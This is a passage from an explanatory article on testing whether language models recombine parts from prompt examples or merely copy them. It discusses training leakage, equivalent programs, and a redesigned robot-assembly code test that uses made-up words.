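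A more surprising result concerns the combinations the documents asked for. In one version, they asked for combinations that they hadn't shown. In another, every requested combination had already appeared on a different word, so the model could have answered by copying both endings from that example. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions using the smaller SmolLM2-360M, with two training runs each. They also tried penalising ten heads for attending to the nearest example's ending:

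| Training condition | P(copy) in the two runs | Writes the missing form |
|---|---|---|
| Documents ask for absent combinations | 0.27, 0.13 | 71%, 84% |
| Documents ask only for shown combinations | 0.27, 0.19 | 65%, 77% |
| Ordinary text with a penalty on copying | 0.56, 0.57 | 0%, 0% |

The models therefore did not need training on absent combinations. Those trained on them scored slightly higher, but two runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Pythia-1.4B also learned to build missing forms when trained directly on prompts that showed every requested combination. After 250 steps it copied more strongly than before, with D at +21. By step 500, D was negative, and from step 1,000 the model ranked the missing form first on 70–78% of prompts.

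Yang and colleagues think repeated practice in answering questions with temporary definitions was what mattered. This fits the results of Lake and Baroni and of Mondorf and colleagues, whose networks also benefited from practice at reproducing answers already in the prompt.

The penalty on copying reduced the ten heads' attention to the nearest ending from over 30% to less than 1%, as intended, but the model still never produced the missing form.

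Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suppressed copying much more broadly. They trained a model with a billion parameters from scratch and left out of the training signal every token that it could have predicted by repeating an earlier sequence. Its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences ended up 66% lower than an ordinary model's. They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China:

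| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | Ordinary model | Model with less copying |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts where no example has the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

So some of the ordinary model's success came from copying answers that happened to be in the prompt, and learning these tasks didn't depend on being good at copying. This result doesn't conflict with the failure of the penalty, because most of these tasks draw on knowledge in the weights, and a model that can recall Cairo may still be unable to join two endings it has just read about.

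### Gains that stayed with the practised format

Yang and colleagues next trained small add-on modules, called adapters, for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote the missing form on 4% to 94% of prompts before training and on 91% to 100% afterwards. These gains didn't extend to other tests of recombination. On a version of SCAN with examples in the prompt, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell by 17 to 22 points. One version of Llama-3.1 gained 12 points on another task but lost 7 on SCAN.

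Training SmolLM2-360M on the artificial documents improved its scores on the test with made-up endings and also on versions with symbols or real Quechua endings. Those versions keep the same layout of definitions, combinations and a request. The models seem to have learned to handle that layout rather than to combine things in general.

A different kind of exercise had almost the opposite effect. A language model rewrote real documents as short exercises that define a label, term or rule and ask a question that depends on it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises, then had it classify texts using invented category names. Accuracy was 17.6 points higher on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, and 17.2 points higher on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, than after fine-tuning on the original documents. But P(copy) on the made-up words didn't change. A model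 can evidently get much better at using labels defined in a prompt without getting any better at combining two of them.

P(copy) measures one use of the prompt, and the training experiments show that other uses can improve separately. This is a good reason not to treat it as a general score for in-context learning.

### Symbols, spelling and larger models

A model's place on the scale depends partly on how the prompt presents the task. The version with symbols replaces the endings with two-character codes after the heading "Codebook" and has no made-up word.

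| Model | P(copy) with endings | P(copy) with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the models is the same, but Pythia-2.8B prefers the copied answer in one version and the correct answer in the other, so it would be wrong to call it a copier without naming the version. OLMo-2-7B's training history also looks different with symbols. Its accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, around the same time as control shifted, without a long delay. It wrote missing combinations on 15% of prompts well before it wrote half of the shown ones.

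Spelling also has a large effect. When hyphens separated the parts of Quechua words, as in "tanta-y-pi", the four best Qwen models ranked the correct form first on 83–100% of prompts. In standard spelling, "tantaypi", Qwen3-8B did so on 42% of prompts, and eight of the ten models tested did so on 10% or less. Yang and colleagues point out that the tokenizer often puts the end of the stem and the first suffix in the same token, which hides the boundary the model needs.

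None of the versions involves writing a program. Code for the robot's board puts type and colour in fixed slots separated by commas, which may make recombination easier than with endings. An evaluator could build a similar prompt with invented symbols for two types and two colours, show three of the four pairs, and compare the probabilities of the correct and copied lines. Until someone does this, P(copy) for endings is only indirect evidence about models that write code.

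The largest of the 17 models has 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the training experiments has 8 billion. Qwen3-8B already had a nearly perfect score, so the current test is probably too easy for the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any of these.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, GPT-4o, along with several open models. They gave the models descriptions of invented languages, with no example outputs, and asked them to write or translate text. At least one model clearly followed each of the rules they analysed, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models can't have copied a solved example, because the prompts contained none. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on Yang and colleagues' task, where the prompt includes examples it could copy.

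### Imperfect copying of random words

Even plain copying works better on some inputs than on others. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia and Llama models sequences of random words, which almost certainly didn't occur in their training data. The simplest task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters did this correctly at least 93% of the time, so these models weren't just recalling memorised text.

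In another task, each example had four random words followed by one of them, always from the same position. The model had to find the position and give the corresponding word from a new list:

| Position of the answer | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 88% |
| Second | 22% | 40% |
| Third | 30% | 34% |
| Fourth | 90% | 99% |

"Give the second word" is no more complicated than "give the last word", so a model that had learned the general rule should do about equally well on both. But Pythia-12B did no better on the middle positions than picking one of the four words at random. Accuracy on the simple repetition task also fell for every size of Pythia as the tokens became rarer. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that ignores what the symbols are.

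They also argue that larger models and more training are unlikely to remove these limits. The gap between common and rare tokens did level off during training, and it was about the same for all the Pythia models they compared. But the largest had 12 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for models that are much bigger and trained on far more text.

If a test uses very unusual invented symbols, a model may fail because it can't reliably repeat them, even if it can identify which ones to combine. Checking that the model can reproduce combinations already in the prompt, as Yang and colleagues did, will catch most such cases.

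### Analogy in English word formation

Linguists have long debated whether people form new words by rule or by analogy with similar words. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about GPT-J. They made up 50 adjectives for each of four endings and checked whether GPT-J was more likely to turn them into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness".

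For comparison, they trained two much simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's own training text. One is rule-based and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other is exemplar-based and picks the ending whose stored words are most similar in total. The table shows how often the better version of each agreed with GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Made-up example | Rule model | Exemplar model |
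|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89% | 89% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66% | 69% |
| -ous | momogorous | 66% | 70% |

The first two rows can't distinguish rules from analogy, because English is so regular there that both models always predict the same ending. The red washer has the same problem. The other two endings are more variable. For the made-up adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicted "-ity", but GPT-J predicted "-ness". The exemplar model also predicted "-ness" when it counted each occurrence of a word separately, mainly because "manipulativeness" is far more common than "manipulativity" in the training text.

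The difference between the two models is small, however, and for "-ive" it isn't statistically significant. Both only roughly approximate GPT-J. Even the exemplar model, the better of the two, differed from GPT-J on about 30% of the variable cases.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about real nouns that were common in its training text, even for very regular endings such as "-ish". They argue that GPT-J therefore doesn't use rules, because a rule would treat common and rare words alike. That is true if a speaker applies the rule every time and doesn't store the results, but GPT-J could have memorised common nouns and still use something like a rule for new ones. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about how it handles made-up words.

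Analogy isn't a mistake here, because English has no single correct noun for "cormasive" and the exemplar model also best matched the choices of 22 native speakers, provided it counted each known word only once. GPT-4 agreed with those speakers less often than GPT-J did on the two variable endings (44% against 63% for "-ive" and 40% against 50% for "-ous").

In Yang and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, the definitions determine the answer, and following the most similar example gives the wrong one. The source of the examples also differs, since GPT-J was drawing on words stored in its weights, whereas the other models had everything they needed in the prompt. Chan and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can generalise differently in these two situations, so it would be consistent for Qwen3-8B to combine endings from its prompt and for GPT-J to rely on analogy for English nouns.

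*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people used the regular relationship between active and passive sentences to generalise from grammatical form alone. The language models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones, which suggests that they had only partly learned to generalise this way.

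## Prior exposure and equivalent combinations as threats to the test

A combination can be missing from the prompt and still not be new. The phrase "red washer" may be common in the model's training data, or the tested combination may do exactly the same thing as one in the examples. Either problem can raise the score of a model that doesn't recombine anything.

### Combination leakage

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call prior exposure "combination leakage", meaning that the training data contains combinations the test treats as unseen. They point out that it gets worse as training sets grow, because larger sets contain more combinations.

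Measuring the effect requires training data that researchers can search. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in a version trained on 400 million public images with captions. For each pair of words they calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

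Here p(a) is the probability that a caption contains word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both words. If "red" is in 10% of captions and "washer" is in 0.1%, both would appear in 0.01% of captions if the words occurred independently. If both actually appear in 0.02%, twice the expected rate, the PMI is log 2. A pair of common words can therefore have a lower PMI than a pair of rare words.

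Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object for CLIP to name and a second object next to it. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must refer to averages over many images, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely second object into real photographs also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points, which suggests that the effect is not just due to the image generator drawing unusual pairs badly. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger versions of CLIP, at 13.4 points for the largest and 14.8 for the smallest. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues likewise found that CLIP's accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the test combinations had occurred in training.

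Prior exposure doesn't always predict accuracy well. In the SCAN experiments of *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), how often the parts and their pairings appeared in the training data was only weakly related to whether a network answered correctly. Few people outside the developer can check a large language model's training text, so evaluators generally know that leakage is likely but not how much it adds to the score. The usual remedy is to replace the familiar words with ones the model can't have seen.

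### Replacing words in COGS

A 2022 experiment tried this on COGS with T5, a Google model pretrained on about a trillion tokens of English. COGS assumes that a network has met "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, but T5 had almost certainly read plenty of sentences with a hedgehog as the object. The experimenters replaced such words with strings like "bahufowu", after checking that the strings were absent from T5's training text. In a second version they added completely new tokens to T5's vocabulary. They then fine-tuned T5 on each version:

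| Words under test | All held-out cases | Words in new roles | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Made-up strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens | 6–32% | 7–37% | 38–79% |

The drop of 14 to 19 points with made-up strings may not measure the contribution of leakage. In the last column, T5 did no better with the strings in familiar roles than in new ones, so most of the loss seems to come from handling strange words at all, not from recombining them.

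With new tokens, T5 did much worse in new roles than in familiar ones, so it did fail to recombine. But new tokens may be unfair to a pretrained model in another way. A small T5 without any pretraining scored 75% on this version, while the same model with full pretraining scored 28%. Pretraining apparently made the model worse at using a token it had never processed before.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the experiment to SCAN and GeoQuery. Again, made-up words hurt pretrained models badly but barely affected models trained from scratch. Leakage would produce this result, but so would a difficulty with unfamiliar words, because every word is unfamiliar to a model that starts from random weights.

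### Teaching made-up words in the prompt

Those experiments changed the models' weights. In a test of in-context learning, the model has to learn the new words from the prompt, which can be difficult. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) gave models short stories about where things are, such as "B is to the left of A", and asked for the direction from one thing to another. One version replaced the direction words with nonsense words. Its prompt contained five worked examples, each giving a story in both nonsense and English, which together covered the whole vocabulary.

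| Steps in the story | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |

GPT-4o fell to guessing level at two steps, and McPheat and colleagues conclude from this that it can't systematically combine the new words. The first row makes this hard to establish, because GPT-4o also failed on 63% of the one-step stories, which require no combining. If a model doesn't know what the words mean, it will get the longer stories wrong however well it combines directions. A test with made-up words therefore needs a separate check that the model has learned the words.

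Familiar objects also make new names harder to use. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models that process both images and text learned invented names from the prompt but used them least for objects that already had ordinary names. GPT-4o mini had an especially strong preference for the ordinary name. If a prompt says that "dax" means washer, a model may still write `'washer'`, so it is safer not to mention washers at all.

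### Whether different tests agree

Sun and colleagues studied how much choices in test design, such as changing the words, matter. They compared six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a set of database questions. If all the tests of recombination measure the same ability, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which compares how two splits rank each pair of models. It is 1 if the splits favour the same model in every pair, 0 if they do so in half the pairs and −1 if they do so in none.

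| Splits compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, after retraining the models | 0.76 |
| Different splits of the same dataset | 0.38 |
| The same kind of split on different datasets | 0.32 |
| All pairs of splits | 0.22 |

Six models make 15 pairs, and an agreement of 0.22 means that the same model scores higher on both splits in about nine of them. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, which Sun and colleagues counted as high. For example, the pretrained models BART and T5 scored 79% and 83% on the held-out cases in COGS, but 0.4% and 95% on SCAN's "jump" test.

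Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since most models scored below 10% on several SCAN splits and their ranking on those splits may mean little. But Sun and colleagues found no relationship between how hard two splits were and how well they agreed. Different definitions of compositionality don't explain the disagreement either, because all four datasets have a split that tests longer outputs than those in training, and agreement among these splits averaged just 0.16.

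Datasets written by people agreed better with each other (0.54) than datasets generated by rules did (0.22). Some of the highest agreements were between a random split and a held-out one, such as 0.84 between GeoQuery's random split and a Spider split with new question templates. Those held-out tests may largely measure how well a model writes database queries.

Sun and colleagues also think controlling for familiar words makes the tests more consistent, but their evidence for this is weak. Among the splits they altered, average agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.66 without SCAN but fell from 0.49 to 0.41 with it.

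None of the six models was a large language model working from a prompt, so these figures may not apply to current systems. They are still a good reason to test code for the robot's board directly rather than infer from a high score on COGS or SCAN that a model will recombine types and colours.

### Asking the model for the rule

Xu and colleagues propose to avoid leakage by showing the model every case, holding none out, and asking it to write a program that produces them. A model that has understood how the parts work can write a short program, while one that hasn't will have to list the cases.

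Their task turns a string of four letters into a 4×4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values, which makes 16 strings, and each letter controls four cells of the grid. In the simplest version the first letter controls the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. In other versions each letter controls a 2×2 block, a column or four random cells.

The score depends on the size of the table of correspondences that the program needs. The best table has one entry for each of the eight letter values, linking that letter to its four cells:

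8 × (1 + 4) = 40

A program that lists all the cases has 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 cells:

16 × (4 + 16) = 320

Every string for which the program produces a wrong grid adds another 20. The final score rescales the total so that 40 or less becomes 100 and 320 or more becomes 0. Xu and colleagues tested 11 models on 30 sets of grids for each version. These are six of them:

| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
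|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 43 | 30 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four versions are equally compositional, so a model that looked for what each letter controls should do about equally well on all four. Instead, the scores depend on how easy the pattern is to see when the grid is written as lines of text. Even shuffling which letter goes with which row lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 90 to 27. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the best current models would probably do much better.

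Low scores had two different causes. On random cells, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost every grid correctly, but mostly by listing them, while Qwen-Max wrote short programs that got about 15 of the 16 grids wrong. Listing the grids is a valid answer to a request for a program that produces them, so Gemini's low score may partly reflect the kind of program it wrote rather than what it was able to work out.

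Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary held-out test, with eight strings in the prompt and the rest as test items. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 100% of the new strings right with rows, 87% with blocks and 53% with columns, but its scores for writing the rule were 65, 2 and 0. The model wrote the program correctly every time when the researchers described the rule in words, so poor programming doesn't explain the gap.

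A model can often give the right answer for a new combination without stating the rule that produces it, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to explain grammar. Asking the model to write the rule provides useful extra evidence, especially when it succeeds, because a short correct program can't be a copy of any single example. Failure is less informative, and the method is hard to extend because the researchers had to write their own procedures for turning each program into a table of correspondences.

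### Composition equivalence

Suppose no one has ever seen the combination before, in training or in the prompt. It may still not require a new answer. Take two operations on strings: "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, and "shift" replaces each letter with the next one, with "z" becoming "a". The examples show sorting followed by shifting, and the test reverses the order:

| Program | Result for "dcb" | Result for "zab" |
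|---|---|---|
| Sort, then shift (in the examples) | cde | bca |
| Shift, then sort (in the test) | cde | abc |

A model can pass on "dcb" by treating the new program as the old one, because the two programs give different outputs only when the string contains a "z". About 77% of random strings of six different letters have no "z", so a model that ignored the order would score about 77% on this test.

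*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, a November 2026 paper, studies this problem in detail. It defines two programs as equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Since many programs agree on only some inputs, the researchers ran each pair on 1,000 random inputs and linked the two if they agreed at least 1% of the time. Programs connected by a chain of links belong to the same equivalence class. The key quantity is then the share of test programs that have an equivalent in the training data:

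δ = (test programs in the same class as a training program) / (all test programs)

The researchers trained small transformers on two sets of six operations. The first set contains random substitution ciphers, each of which replaces every letter with a fixed other letter. Different sequences of these ciphers almost never compute the same thing. The second set contains more ordinary string operations, such as sorting, shifting, extracting the vowels and finding the most common letter, and many different sequences of these are equivalent.

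Some of the transformers learned only from final answers. On ciphers, they mastered the training sequences but got 0% of the unseen ones right, at every length from two to six operations. The researchers then added an operation that does nothing, wherever it appears in a sequence. Most test sequences now had an equivalent in training, so accuracy became nearly perfect even though the models hadn't become better at combining ciphers.

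For the ordinary string operations, the researchers controlled how many test programs had an equivalent in the training data:

| Test programs with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 6% | 10% | 22% | 45% | 78% |

A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained Google model, showed the same pattern. Accuracy also depended heavily on how strictly equivalence was defined. In another comparison, accuracy on test programs with no equivalent in training was 4% when programs were linked if they agreed on at least 1% of inputs. It was 84% when they had to agree on at least 95%, because many test programs had a partial equivalent in training that the 95% definition missed. That definition would treat "sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" as unrelated.

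The ciphers are clearer evidence than the string operations, because string-operation programs in the same class often end with the same operations. Removing a class from training may therefore also remove most of the practice with that ending, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

### Module coverage

That second difficulty has a name of its own. Module coverage is the extent to which each operation, or module, appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training and in the test. The researchers measured the mismatch in positions as

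D = (1/k) × Σⱼ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j)

where k is the number of operations in a program. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as the test makes more use of things that were rare in training. If "sort" comes first in 90% of two-step training programs and "shift" in the other 10%, and the test reverses these figures, D is about 1.76. If an operation comes first in the test but never did so in training, D is infinite. Shi and colleagues' reversed programs, in which one group of operations had always come before the other, are a case of this kind.

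Accuracy fell steadily as D increased, including for transformers that had learned to write out the result of every step. These models had recombined ciphers almost perfectly when coverage was even. They handled unseen combinations much better than the models trained on final answers, but they still depended on having seen each operation in roughly the right place.

Equivalent combinations remain a problem even when models write out their steps. On the string operations, these models sometimes got an intermediate result wrong but the final answer right, which suggests that they had found a shortcut. With ciphers, where no shortcut existed, the steps and the final answer were right equally often. An evaluator who can see a model's steps can therefore check for shortcuts by comparing how often the steps and the final answer are right.

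### Llama 3 and equivalent solutions

The same paper includes a case study with real code from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with several human-written solutions to each. Two solutions to the same problem can look very different but compute the same function. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a solution and an input and asked for the output.

The experiment used nine problems with six solutions each, and the model was fine-tuned on 100,000 items. The training data included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems, while the total amount of training data stayed the same.

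The model became much better at predicting outputs for the nine problems when the training data included other solutions to them. Without those solutions, it improved very little on most of the problems. Replacing the function names with random strings made no real difference, so the model wasn't just recognising a name. It had probably learned what each function does and used that to answer, instead of following the unfamiliar code line by line.

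There were exceptions, such as the function `minLength`, where accuracy rose without any equivalent solutions in training, perhaps because a similar function appeared under another name. The solutions also differed in length and in the libraries they used, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole effect.

### How few new combinations can remain

A random split can leave few new combinations to test. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (September 2026), Cristiano Capone used 30 operations on coloured grids, such as rotating a grid, recolouring it or letting its cells fall to one side, and held out 212 pairs of operations and 300 triples. Capone compared each of these with every training program and found that only 6 of the pairs and 100 of the triples computed anything new.

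Different combinations of steps can produce the same grid. Rotating and then recolouring gives the same result as recolouring and then rotating, and two rotations often amount to a single one. A step can also do nothing. If one step changes every cell of colour 9 to colour 3, a later step that changes 9 to 1 has nothing left to change, so a combination of three steps that includes both is equivalent to a combination of two.

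The largest source of overlap may be the variation added to the training data. Each training item was randomly rotated or reflected, and its colours were swapped. For example, a quarter turn and a change of colours would convert the training program "let cells fall left, then change red to blue" into "let cells fall up, then change green to yellow". If that second pair is on the held-out list, the network has already trained on it.

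Capone tested for matches on 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones, which makes a false match unlikely but can't prove that two programs always agree. The proportion of new triples also depends on the operations. In a second library with 17 different operations, over 200 of the 300 held-out triples were new.

Single placements on the robot's board avoid the problem of equivalent combinations, because a red washer and a red screw always leave different boards. Larger objects can have this problem. If two components sit side by side, the robot can place either one first and end with the same board, so a test that holds out one order of the two lines doesn't hold out a new combination. Comparing the finished boards would reveal such cases.

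### When prior knowledge is legitimate

Someone who wants to use a model on an assembly line might reply that none of this matters. They would welcome a model that builds the red washer correctly because it has already read a lot of Python, just as an employer would welcome a programmer who already knew the language.

That is right if the question is whether the system works. The best test of that uses the real components and instructions and lets the model use everything it knows. Kranti and colleagues were partly asking this question, and their execution scores are a reasonable answer to it for the models they tested.

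Leakage can still make a score misleading if the test combinations are more familiar than those on the assembly line. Red washers are easy to find in ordinary text, but a factory's own parts may not be. CLIP was less accurate on unusual pairs of objects even when each object was common. The test items should therefore be about as unusual as the factory's parts.

Prior knowledge makes it hard to tell whether a model learned to combine values from the prompt. CodeLlama-34B, for example, got every board right without examples. To test for this learning, the evaluator has to build items that the model can't solve without the examples.

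### The red washer in made-up words

Here is how the red-washer item could look after such a repair. Made-up words replace the component types, colours and places in the instruction, and unrelated made-up symbols replace them in the code. The arguments of `put` also come in a different order from the words in the instruction. The prompt calls them only "first", "second" and "third", and contains these examples:

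| Instruction | Code |
|---|---|
| Place a tefa nelu at ruvo | `put(board, 'wex', 'sef', 'zat')` |
| Place a goru pido at jeba | `put(board, 'nof', 'bru', 'mik')` |
| Place a mubi vasu at siko | `put(board, 'tul', 'kib', 'lof')` |
| Place a mubi nelu at hapo | `put(board, 'hib', 'kib', 'zat')` |

The test instruction is "Place a goru nelu at siko". The evaluator knows this means a red washer in a particular cell, but the prompt does not include this translation. A short program translates the symbols back into ordinary calls to `put`, so the simulator can still check the board.

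The examples are enough to work out the answer. The first and fourth instructions share only "nelu", and their code shares only `'zat'`, in the third slot. The third and fourth instructions share "mubi", and their code shares `'kib'`, in the second slot. The places must therefore go in the first slot, so "siko" maps to `'tul'`, from the third example, and "goru" maps to `'bru'`, from the second.

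| What the model does | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Works out each value | `put(board, 'tul', 'bru', 'zat')` | Red washer in the right cell |
| Copies the first example | `put(board, 'wex', 'sef', 'zat')` | Blue washer in the wrong cell |
| Copies it and changes the colour | `put(board, 'wex', 'bru', 'zat')` | Red washer in the wrong cell |
| Finds the symbols but not their order | `put(board, 'bru', 'zat', 'tul')` | Error |

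No example shares more than one value with the test item, so the prompt is strict.

Without the examples, a model has no way to connect "goru" with `'bru'`. If the prompt lists the four symbols allowed in the first slot and the three allowed in each of the others, a random guess has a 1 in 36 chance of being right. If it lists no symbols, the chance is practically zero. A score well above 1 in 36 must therefore come from the examples. The evaluator should generate new words for every prompt, as Yang and colleagues did with their made-up endings, so that later models can't learn the vocabulary from a published test.

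The model has a general skill at solving such puzzles from its training, which no choice of words can remove, but it can't already know what these words mean. The evaluator can also ask directly which symbol stands for "goru", to tell a failure to combine from a failure to learn the vocabulary. McPheat and colleagues' results suggest that this check is worth doing.

The repair makes the test much less realistic. No worker will ever ask for a goru nelu, and a model that fails on one may be excellent at placing red washers. The new item also no longer requires the model to convert rows and columns into numbers that start from 0, which was useful for catching models that copy. Nor can the model use knowledge that a good system ought to use, such as the fact that nothing will balance on top of a screw.

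A compromise is to keep the instruction in English and replace only the symbols in the code. Many companies label their parts with arbitrary symbols, so "Place a red washer" might require `'K4'` and `'709'`. The item would be easier because the model would know which word is the colour, but it would still have to learn the symbols from the examples.
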